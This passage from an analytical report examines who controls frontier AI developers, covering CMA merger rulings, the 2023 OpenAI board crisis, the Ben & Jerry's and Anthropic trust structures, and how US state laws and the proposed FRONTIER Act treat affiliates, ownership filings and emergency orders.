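| Microsoft and OpenAI | A high level of material influence, dating from 2019 | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control |
| Google and Anthropic | No material influence | Google had not reached the lowest level |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Undecided | The deal failed both size tests |

The outcomes for Microsoft and Google differed largely because OpenAI depended more on Microsoft than Anthropic did on Google. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and held an exclusive licence, and it admitted to having material influence over OpenAI. Google's supply and distribution agreements with Anthropic were non-exclusive, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The CMA treats dependence as central when it assesses computing contracts in general. It also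 accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral, as the law firm Weil noted.

In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA decided the case on Anthropic's size. It said that Amazon's rights could in principle contribute to material influence but did not need to decide whether they did, so the case does not show that Amazon lacks influence. Anthropic has grown so much since then that it would probably pass a turnover test today.

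The CMA could no longer review how Microsoft first gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, because the deadline had passed. In January 2025, two months before the decision, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity over OpenAI's computing power, and the CMA relied on this change when it found that Microsoft did not have de facto control. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the decision was not "a clean bill of health" on competition.

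The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reports that critics linked the outcome to changes in the CMA's political environment. Politics may have played a part, but the change in the contract is enough to explain the outcome.

An analyst can rely on the CMA's evidence more safely than on its conclusions. The CMA tests for influence over commercial policy as a whole, so a supplier that could stop one training run but had no say in strategy might not meet even the lowest threshold, material influence. Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's business, but the published decision contains no example of Microsoft stopping a model's development.

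### Hiring a laboratory's leaders without buying it

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the AI developer Inflection, along with most of its staff. It also licensed Inflection's models, and reportedly paid about $650 million in all. Microsoft did not buy the company, which kept its own shareholders and board and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

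Microsoft's deal with Inflection left voting power at Inflection almost unchanged. But the people who could train Inflection's next large model now worked for Microsoft, so the decision to start that training run had in effect moved there. Inflection's directors could still vote to build a frontier model, but they would have had to hire another team first.

The CMA decided in September 2024 that the team and the associated rights amounted to a business, which made the deal a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition. An AI law that covers only share purchases would miss such a deal. It might also leave the duties for an existing model with a company that no longer employs the people who understand the model. An analyst should therefore check where a developer's senior researchers work now, and who else has a licence to its models.

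### Golden shares and government stakes

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over listed steps, whatever its share of the company's value. The US government obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, buy US Steel. The company needs the consent of President Trump or his designee before it can, among other things:

- reduce the investment that Nippon Steel promised;
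- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- move production or jobs out of the country;
- close or idle certain plants.

After Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments will hold these powers. The share also lets the president appoint a director.

In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision within weeks, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that the president would use the government's golden share. The government can therefore block a plant closure. It would have the same power over an AI developer if its veto covered releasing a model or starting a training run above a certain size, but it could not use the veto to order a release.

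The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to its power over that company. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake worth billions of dollars, but it received no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It has much more power over US Steel, where it holds a single share that it received for free.

China uses "special management shares", usually stakes of about 1% in a technology company or one of its subsidiaries. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said the arrangement concerns its media licences in China and does not affect its business abroad.

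One director out of three cannot win a vote alone, so this stake fails the test unless the subsidiary's articles also give the state a veto. The Chinese government can already give the company orders as its regulator, so the director mainly gives it earlier information and a voice inside the company. The stake is easy to miss because it is in a subsidiary, not in ByteDance's parent company in the Cayman Islands. An analyst tracing control upwards should look for special rights at every level of the chain.

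### Proxy boards and voting trusts

Governments can also take control away from an owner. An American company needs a security clearance to do classified work, and if the company has a controlling foreign owner, federal rules require measures to limit that owner's power. The strictest measures are a voting trust, in which the owner transfers legal title to its shares to trustees, and a proxy agreement, in which it keeps the shares but transfers the voting rights.

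The trustees or proxy holders must be US citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner. They sit on the board and run the company independently. The owner still receives the profits and can keep a right to approve a few major steps:

1. selling the company's assets or a substantial part of them;
2. a merger or reorganisation;
3. pledging the company's shares as security for a debt;
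4. dissolving the company;
5. filing for bankruptcy.

A milder measure, the special security agreement, lets the foreign owner keep a representative on the board but adds independent directors and restricts access to classified work.

If Tarn Holdings were a foreign company and Tarn Models did classified work under a proxy agreement, counting votes would still identify Marsh as the controller. But Marsh could no longer replace the directors of Tarn Models for refusing to ship a model on the first of the month. The proxy holders, who own none of the company, would control that decision.

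## Testing whether formal control holds in a dispute

Charters and contracts can establish who may refuse a covered decision, but only disputes give evidence of whether the refusal would last. For each structure, an analyst should ask what would happen in the week after the controller refused something that the executives, staff or investors badly wanted.

There are few public cases, and they probably make control look weaker than it is, because a refusal that everyone accepts rarely becomes news. For example, OpenAI's safety committee twice delayed a release, but outsiders know this only because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit.

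### OpenAI in November 2023

On the morning of Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had a board of six and full legal control of the business beneath it. Microsoft owned 49% of that business but had no say in who sat on the board. Four directors had decided to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever (also the company's chief scientist), Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard working paper, Fried and Reiter (2026) pieced together the next five days from press reports.

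At noon on Friday, the directors told Altman on a video call that they had removed him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman resigned in protest. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the removal only minutes before the public did.

Over the weekend, Microsoft, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company collapse. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Legally, the director had a point, because OpenAI had warned every investor to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". On Sunday the board stood by its decision and replaced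 Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, with colleagues, to run a new AI research team.

On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Talks continued through Tuesday, and on Wednesday 22 November the board announced that Altman would come back and that every director except D'Angelo would leave. Three of the four directors who had fired Altman therefore lost their seats. TIME counted only three directors who had fired him, presumably leaving out Sutskever because he had changed sides.

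Although nobody legally overruled the board, it lost because the staff could leave together and Microsoft had offered them somewhere to work, with money, computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many employees also held shares in a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion, and those shares would have been worth little if it collapsed. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of OpenAI but had only 70 people left working there.

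The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board held back a model. These directors removed a popular chief executive without giving staff a specific example of what he had done wrong. If a board delayed one model for six weeks because it had failed a named test, it would be asking much less of its employees, so a mass resignation seems far less likely.

### What the 2026 trial added

Elon Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Several people from the 2023 dispute testified under oath.

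Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported depositions by McCauley and Toner. McCauley, who joined the board in 2018 according to Piedmont Exedra, said that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman. Toner said that safety was "deeply related" to the original mission and became less of a priority once OpenAI had a for-profit arm. Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

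This testimony supports the reason the board gave in 2023, that it had lost confidence in Altman, and suggests that concern about safety was part of the background. It also shows how poorly the directors had prepared. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Yet within three days of the dismissal, Murati, the board's first choice to replace Altman, signed the letter demanding his return. She had her own doubts about him, but may have preferred his return to the end of the company. During those days she texted him "Sam this is very bad", as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial exhibits.

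The directors had also lacked information. Fried and Reiter cite a report that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward, so it could not have stopped the release, whatever its powers.

The witnesses had their own interests. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats in the dispute, and Murati now runs a rival developer. Altman testified in turn that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself and, after his death, for his children.

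Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. Musk's claims were about the nonprofit's mission and the defendants' loyalty to it, so the verdict does not settle whether the 2023 board had good reason to dismiss Altman, or whether a better-prepared board would have prevailed.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

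Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics, had a board with much narrower powers than OpenAI's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven and took two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board looked after the company's social mission, its charitable giving and the integrity of the brand, and it could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed all the staff.

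The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The board says that it objected in 2008 when the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever agreed to keep it open.

On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. It would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its products in Israel, after the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not wanted that sentence, but the website's staff worked for the chief executive, so the board could only send its own statement to NBC.

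Zinger sued, and in June 2022, six months before his licence would have ended, Unilever settled by giving him the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. He can now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The board sued Unilever on 5 July, after the transfer had closed, and settled in December. No court decided whether Unilever had broken the 2000 agreement.

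In the settlement with the directors, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and it later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. But Unilever then refused to fund the groups that the chair, Anuradha Mittal, chose, and the board sued again in November 2024.

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting time already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, only the parent's two appointees remained. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes. If the changes stand, the parent will have taken over, within weeks, a board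 that had chosen its own members for 25 years.

The dispute's cost to Unilever is hard to measure because neither of the two estimates cited here separates the ice-cream dispute from other causes. Fried and Reiter write that almost $10 billion of market value disappeared in a very short period, but also that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. The shares fell by up to 6% that July, and the financial press blamed rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when Unilever's failed bid for part of the drug company GSK also angered many shareholders.

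In response to the announcement, at least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, which Gioino puts at almost $1 billion in total. But selling existing shares takes no cash from the company, because the shares just pass to another investor.

### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's leaders wanted a formal power to refuse their parent company, Google, but never got one. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly got it to promise an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. Google never published the names of the board's members. According to press reports in 2021, DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, possibly like a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

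The talks gave DeepMind no right that a court could enforce, because an offer binds nobody until the parties agree to it. A signed agreement might not have helped much more. A magazine reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement from the time of the sale would put an ethics board in charge of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If Google broke such an agreement, DeepMind would probably be the company with the right to sue, but its owner can replace any director who votes to sue. The founders might also have a claim as sellers, but only if the contract gave them one.

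An analyst who finds a promise from a parent company should ask who could sue over it and who appoints that person. Ben & Jerry's merger agreement with Unilever entitled Ben & Jerry's itself to a court order against breaches, and its independent directors could outvote Unilever's two appointees when they decided to sue. The same questions matter at OpenAI because its safety committee relies partly on a contract between the Foundation and the business, and nine people sit on the boards of both.

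### Whether guardians who can overrule investors do harm

Fried and Reiter use OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's to argue that "self-appointed mission guardians" may do too much as well as too little. These guardians choose their own successors and may put a mission ahead of investors' returns. Most critics of such arrangements expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares.

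Fried and Reiter argue that a company can pay its managers according to profit but cannot reward guardians for serving the mission well, because it has no comparable measure of how far it has benefited humanity. Investors cannot replace the guardians either, so a guardian with poor judgment may go on until the damage is done. This can harm both investors and the mission as the guardians themselves understood it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Zinger's right to sell in Israel is now permanent. Altman still runs OpenAI, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have left.

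Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of these disputes. The paper is also explicitly concerned with investors' interests and does not settle whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI.

It finds only three companies of this kind, OpenAI, Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic, and only in the first two are investors unable to remove the guardians. Both of those had a public crisis, but two cases are almost no evidence of how often such arrangements fail, and Ben & Jerry's went two decades without one. The claim about harm to the mission can't be tested, because nobody knows what would have happened without the crises. Safety researchers did leave OpenAI after 2023. Jan Leike, a safety leader there, said when he quit in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he might have left even if the board had never acted.

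Both cases also fit the explanation that the guardians had enough authority to start a fight but too little practical power to win it. Unilever could transfer the trademarks and controlled the staff and the website, and OpenAI's directors had almost no employees on their side. This explanation supports giving guardians more practical power, or narrower decisions to make, at least as strongly as it supports letting investors remove them.

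### Anthropic's "kill switch"

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's version is safer for investors because a supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without its consent, a power they call a "kill switch". They expect trustees who know about this power to avoid unreasonable demands. They also expect investors not to use it when humanity really is at risk, if only because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. Fried told Gioino that the guardians can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

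The opposing view is that the same power makes the trust ineffective, because trustees who expect to be removed will never refuse anything that matters. Fried and Reiter concede part of this, writing that the power makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

The two sides differ most over uncertain dangers. If testers could prove that a model would cause a catastrophe, investors would want to stop it too, and Anthropic would hardly need a trust. But suppose the testers put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, and a six-month delay would cost $30 billion. Shareholders would bear the loss from the delay, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The shareholders could sincerely judge the trustees unreasonable and vote to remove them. The switch would then deter the trustees in the kind of case Anthropic created the trust to handle. A very high threshold would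 reduce both that problem and the protection for investors that Fried and Reiter value.

The company's stock-market listing has made their account of who holds the switch out of date. The paper, dated 3 May 2026, relies on the earlier charter. It notes that the co-founders' shares might let them block the switch, and predicts that a listing would dilute those shares and weaken the block. Instead, the Class F share protects the founders' majority of the general votes from dilution.

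Unless the new charter lowered the old 85% threshold and counts only Class A votes, outside investors need the founders' votes to use the switch and can no longer rely on it for protection from the trustees. The trustees would then have more to fear from the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, and whose decisions the trustees may one day need to oppose.

Even under the earlier charter, the trust's majority on the board was weaker than it looked. The trust had four of the seven seats, but for some matters investors could require the votes of 61% of the directors, which meant five, or the consent of a director whom certain investors had chosen. According to Fried and Reiter, one of the trust's four appointees in April 2026 was a founder, Daniela Amodei.

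### Companies that foundations own

Foundations and trusts have controlled some large companies for decades. A Danish foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and a charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes in the American chocolate company Hershey. Their record might reassure anyone who relies on a similar structure at an AI developer.

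*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) studied more than 100 Danish companies under foundation control in the 2000s. Earlier research had found such companies about as profitable, on average, as those with ordinary owners. This study compared them with one another and found better financial performance where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management, for example by having different members. This is a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to keep the two boards apart. Still, the finding is weak evidence against OpenAI's argument for sharing nine directors.

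Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, studied the Hershey trustees' plan, announced in July 2002, to sell their controlling stake in the company. The shares rose by over 25% more than the general market would explain. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale and won a temporary court order against it. The trustees then gave up, and the shares fell by nearly 12%. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, though share prices don't measure what the town gained by keeping its main employer. The trustees held most of the votes, but a state official who owned no shares stopped them within weeks. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's Foundation, so they could intervene in a similar way.

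Fried and Reiter give a good reason not to take much comfort from Hershey or Novo Nordisk. The school and foundation behind them get their money from the business, so their missions depend on its profits. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have more public-spirited controllers but no outside investors who might object. Studies of such companies are good evidence that a controller without owners can run a business well for a long time, but they offer little evidence on whether it would stop a profitable product for being dangerous.

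### A checklist for disputes

An analyst can put five questions to any structure:

1. **Information.** Would the controller hear about a training run or release early enough to stop it, and from someone other than the chief executive?
2. **A replacement team.** Has a capable person agreed to run the company tomorrow, and would enough engineers work for that person?
3. **Money.** Could the controller pay for lawyers, staff and computing power for several months if investors and suppliers turned against it?
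4. **Staff support.** Would most researchers stay, given what their shares are worth and what rivals would offer them?
5. **A power short of dismissal.** Can the controller delay one run or one release without removing anybody?

| | OpenAI's board, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's board, 2021 | OpenAI Foundation, late 2026 | Anthropic's trust, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Poor; reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release afterwards | Good on the licence | The safety committee's chair sees what the company's directors see | May ask for information; had five days' notice of some major deals under the earlier charter |
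| Replacement team | None that lasted | None; Unilever chose the chief executive | None known | None known |
| Money | Depended on Microsoft | Depended on Unilever | A 26% stake, and resources that the company must supply | A modest allowance from Anthropic |
| Staff support | About 700 of 770 opposed it | Staff worked for Unilever's appointee | Untested | Untested |
| Power short of dismissal | Yes, but it dismissed Altman | Yes, over the trademark; Unilever got round it | Yes, its committee can halt a release | No |

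Founders who also run their companies are in a stronger position. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX can order a halt as chief executive, and nobody can remove them against their will. They would still need enough staff to stay, but they would not need a replacement team or a shareholder vote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a weaker position at Alphabet, because they hold no executive post and can replace the board only if they act together.

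The last question deserves the most weight, because a controller with a narrow power can act without most of the other things on the list. OpenAI's committee delayed two releases without needing a new chief executive or outside money. A controller that can only replace directors or dismiss the chief executive needs all of those things at once, and is likely to hesitate until the model has already been released.

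## What AI laws say about owners, affiliates and signatures

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release because the OpenAI group's internal documents give it that power. A law can also impose a duty or a halt, but only on the people and companies its text covers. How far a law reaches depends on who bears its duties, whether affiliates count towards its size threshold, whether any duty binds the parent company, and who must sign.

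Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

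Congress has passed nothing comparable. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026 and later split it into separate bills. One of these is the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). No part of the package had reached the House floor.

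The table also covers the EU's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice. The entries for the Great American AI Act are based on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the Act with the state laws.

| Text | Status | Who bears the duties | Do affiliates count towards the threshold? | Does any duty bind the parent? | Who must sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | The developer | Yes, $500 million in annual revenue | No | Nobody |
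| New York RAISE Act | Law from 1 January 2027 | The developer | Yes, $500 million | No | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | The developer | Yes, $500 million | No | The lead outside auditor |
| EU AI Act | Law | The provider, which puts the model on the market under its own name | There is no revenue threshold | Only if the parent is itself the provider | Nobody, for general-purpose models |
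| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Each company that signs | There is no revenue threshold | No | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The developer | Yes, revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Only under an emergency order, if the parent counts as an affiliate or knowingly joins in the suspended activity | Outside auditors and verifiers |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split up | The developer | Probably; its definition largely follows the state laws | None described | Nobody described |

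None of these texts requires an officer of the developer to sign a statement about a frontier model.

### How a parent's revenue brings a laboratory within the law

The three state laws define a "large frontier developer" as one that exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold "together with its affiliates". Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model and earns $40 million a year, and a company with $300 billion in annual revenue owns all of it. The parent is an affiliate, so the total is $300.04 billion, and the laboratory is a large frontier developer even though its own revenue is far below the threshold.

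The laboratory's extra duties under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit. In both states, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Without its parent's revenue, the laboratory would still have to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but neither law sets a penalty for a smaller developer that fails to do so.

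The parent's revenue counts, but the parent has no new duties. Its directors don't have to adopt the framework, read it or make sure the laboratory follows it. If the parent orders a release that breaks the framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the laboratory for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty equals 2.5% of the laboratory's annual revenue and less than two minutes of the parent's revenue.

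Counting affiliates prevents a rich company from avoiding the stricter rules by putting its researchers in a small subsidiary. But it only determines which laboratories are large, not who controls them.

A prosecutor might also argue that the parent is itself a frontier developer. New York and Illinois define a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model or initiates its training, and in both laws "person" includes companies and individuals. If Marsh told Tarn Models to start a training run, a prosecutor could argue that Marsh had "initiated" it. But the phrase more likely exists to cover training runs that have started and not yet finished. New York's definition also refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which fits Tarn Models better than Marsh.

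New York's law also lets a large developer argue that another person or entity is responsible for a harm. The developer could blame its parent company in a lawsuit, but the clause doesn't give anyone a new right to sue the parent.

Illinois requires developers to set up an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns about catastrophic risk. The developer must share these reports with its own officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone accused in a report. A warning from a researcher at Tarn Models would reach that company's board, but the law does not require anyone to pass it on to Tarn Holdings or Marsh.

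### "Directly or indirectly" and "through an intermediary"

New York and Illinois define a company's affiliate as any person that controls the company, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". California's definition uses the same words, according to copies from CounselStack and ThreatCluster's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. A court would almost certainly hold that direct control doesn't have to go through an intermediary, because otherwise the word "directly" would be meaningless. The comma after "indirectly" is slightly awkward because it could suggest the opposite.

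The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a different definition. An affiliate is an entity that:

1. "controls another entity through an intermediary";
2. is controlled by the other entity through that intermediary; or
3. is under common control with the other entity through that intermediary.

The definition of "affiliate" omits the word "directly". Tarn Holdings owns Tarn Models directly, so on a literal reading the two are not affiliates. If Tarn Holdings put an empty company between them, Tarn Holdings would become an affiliate of Tarn Models, but the empty company would not.

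The bill also uses "entity" where the state laws use "person", but does not define it. Its section on ownership filings refers to "persons or entities", which suggests that the drafters did not regard an individual as an entity. As an individual, Marsh is therefore probably outside the definition, despite controlling Tarn Models through an intermediary, Tarn Holdings.

| Holder | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, read literally |
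|---|---|---|
| Tarn Holdings, which owns Tarn Models directly | Affiliate | Not an affiliate, because there is no intermediary |
| Marsh, who controls Tarn Holdings | Affiliate | Probably not, because Marsh is an individual |
| SpaceX, if a subsidiary of X.AI Holdings trains Grok | Affiliate | Affiliate, through X.AI Holdings |
| Anthropic's trust | Affiliate if it has control | Not an affiliate, because it holds its share directly |
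| Anthropic's Founder LLC | Affiliate if it has control | Not an affiliate, because it holds its share directly |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet | Possibly, as a group acting in concert | Probably not, because they are individuals |

The literal reading could change which duties apply. The bill's top tier, "very large" developers, covers those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months. Suppose the laboratory with $40 million in annual revenue spent $12 billion of its parent's money over three years. It meets the spending threshold, but its own revenue for the period is only $120 million. If the parent is an affiliate, the laboratory is in the top tier and must hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously. Otherwise, it falls to the tier below, which requires a yearly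 audit instead. A company could then avoid the top tier by owning its laboratory directly.

The missing word is probably a drafting mistake. Nobody has given a reason to count a grandparent company but exclude a parent, and doing so would defeat the purpose of counting affiliates. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says only that the tiers are "measured with affiliates". A company's lawyers would still have a serious argument, because the drafters departed from the usual wording, which was available in three state laws. They would press it hardest in a criminal case, where courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

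Illinois includes "trust" in its definition of a person, while New York lists only "business trust". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust and does not run a business for investors, but it probably still counts as a person in New York because the definition ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Under the FRONTIER Act, the trust might fail the definition twice, since lawyers often regard a trust as a legal relationship between trustees and property, not an entity.

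The words about a group acting in concert could also help a state apply its law to people who control a company only jointly. Page and Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, and any four of Anthropic's founders can direct the Class F share. New York would have to show that they were acting in concert, which is easier to show for members of an LLC with voting rules than for two shareholders who happen to agree.

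New York's law, Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act do not define "control." This hardly matters for a wholly owned subsidiary, but at Anthropic the result depends on the definition, because the merger test and the broader foreign-investment test can give different answers. A judge applying New York's law would have to choose between these tests or use the ordinary meaning of the word. Anthropic's own revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, so regulators can apply the threshold without settling the question, and it could stay open for years.

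### Filings on who owns the developer

New York and Illinois will both require large developers to file a statement about their owners from 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. How much it must disclose depends on whether the company is listed:

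- If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement lists everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer, and anyone who did so in the past five years.
- If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only those who beneficially own at least 50%.

Illinois's law uses nearly the same words. New York requires a new statement every two years, and Illinois requires one every year. Both require one sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes.

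Neither law says whether an "interest" in the developer, which is what the threshold measures, means a share of the value or of the votes. While Tarn Holdings is private, Marsh's 13% of the value puts Marsh on the list. If Tarn Holdings went public, Marsh would be on the list only if the state counted Marsh's 60% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg is in almost exactly this position at Meta, so the filing could leave out the person who most clearly controls a major developer.

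Anthropic's filing might not name any owners. The company is publicly listed, so the 50% rule applies, and no holder is known to own half of its value. If ownership were measured by votes, the filing would include Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of the general votes, but probably still not the trust. OpenAI is private, so it would have to list both its Foundation, with 26%, and Microsoft, with about 27%. Those figures would show that Microsoft owns slightly more, though only the Foundation can appoint directors.

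The two rules can also apply to the same company. xAI meets the first condition because it is private, and the second because its parent, SpaceX, is listed. New York's regulator can decide what the form must contain, so it could resolve the overlap by asking for both lists. It could also ask for voting rights and appointment rights, since the law requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office".

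A developer that files late or gives false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the developers that have filed. The laws bar the states from publishing contact details and don't clearly require them to publish owners' names, so outsiders may not see the most useful part of the filings.

The Great American AI Act omitted the ownership filing, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. The FRONTIER Act restores it with the same 5% and 50% thresholds and raises the penalty to $10,000 a day.

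### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

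The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

An order would bind more people than any other duty in these texts:

1. the developer;
2. each of its affiliates;
3. the successors and assigns of the developer and its affiliates;
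4. anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with one of them in the suspended activity.

Anyone in these groups who broke the order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The bill would also make it a crime to wilfully break an order, or to wilfully direct, induce or procure a violation. The maximum sentence would be ten years in prison, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

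These provisions would reach Marsh whether or not Marsh is an affiliate. If the Secretary suspended a release and Tarn Models went ahead because Marsh told its chief executive to, Marsh would have wilfully directed a violation, even though Marsh has no post at Tarn Models and signed nothing. A controlling founder, a parent's chief executive and a trustee would face the same risk.

The orders could also affect a partner that holds a copy of a model. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, and its 27% stake in OpenAI probably does not make it an affiliate. An order from the Secretary suspending the use of an OpenAI model would bind Microsoft if it knew of the order and was working with OpenAI on the suspended activity. If Microsoft ran its own copy without OpenAI's help, it could argue that the order did not apply. The Secretary might then need a separate order against Microsoft, and could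 issue one only if Microsoft had trained a frontier model itself and so counted as a frontier developer.

All of this depends on the Secretary acting. If Marsh tells Tarn Models to release a model and the Secretary has not issued an order, the bill's duties fall on Tarn Models alone. To change that, an official would have to learn about the danger and act before the release, or at least before the harm.

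The people who sign documents under the bill work outside the developer. The lead auditor certifies the yearly audit, and for the largest developers a senior person at the verifier certifies that the verifier's report is accurate and complete. The verifier must also sign an opinion on whether the developer has responded adequately to the verifier's recommendations. The developer sends the government its own report on the assessment, but no named officer has to sign it. Like the Illinois law, the bill requires the auditor to assess how the developer has chosen and empowered the senior staff responsible for its safety framework. An auditor could report that Iyer had no real power to delay a release, but the bill would not require Marsh to change that.

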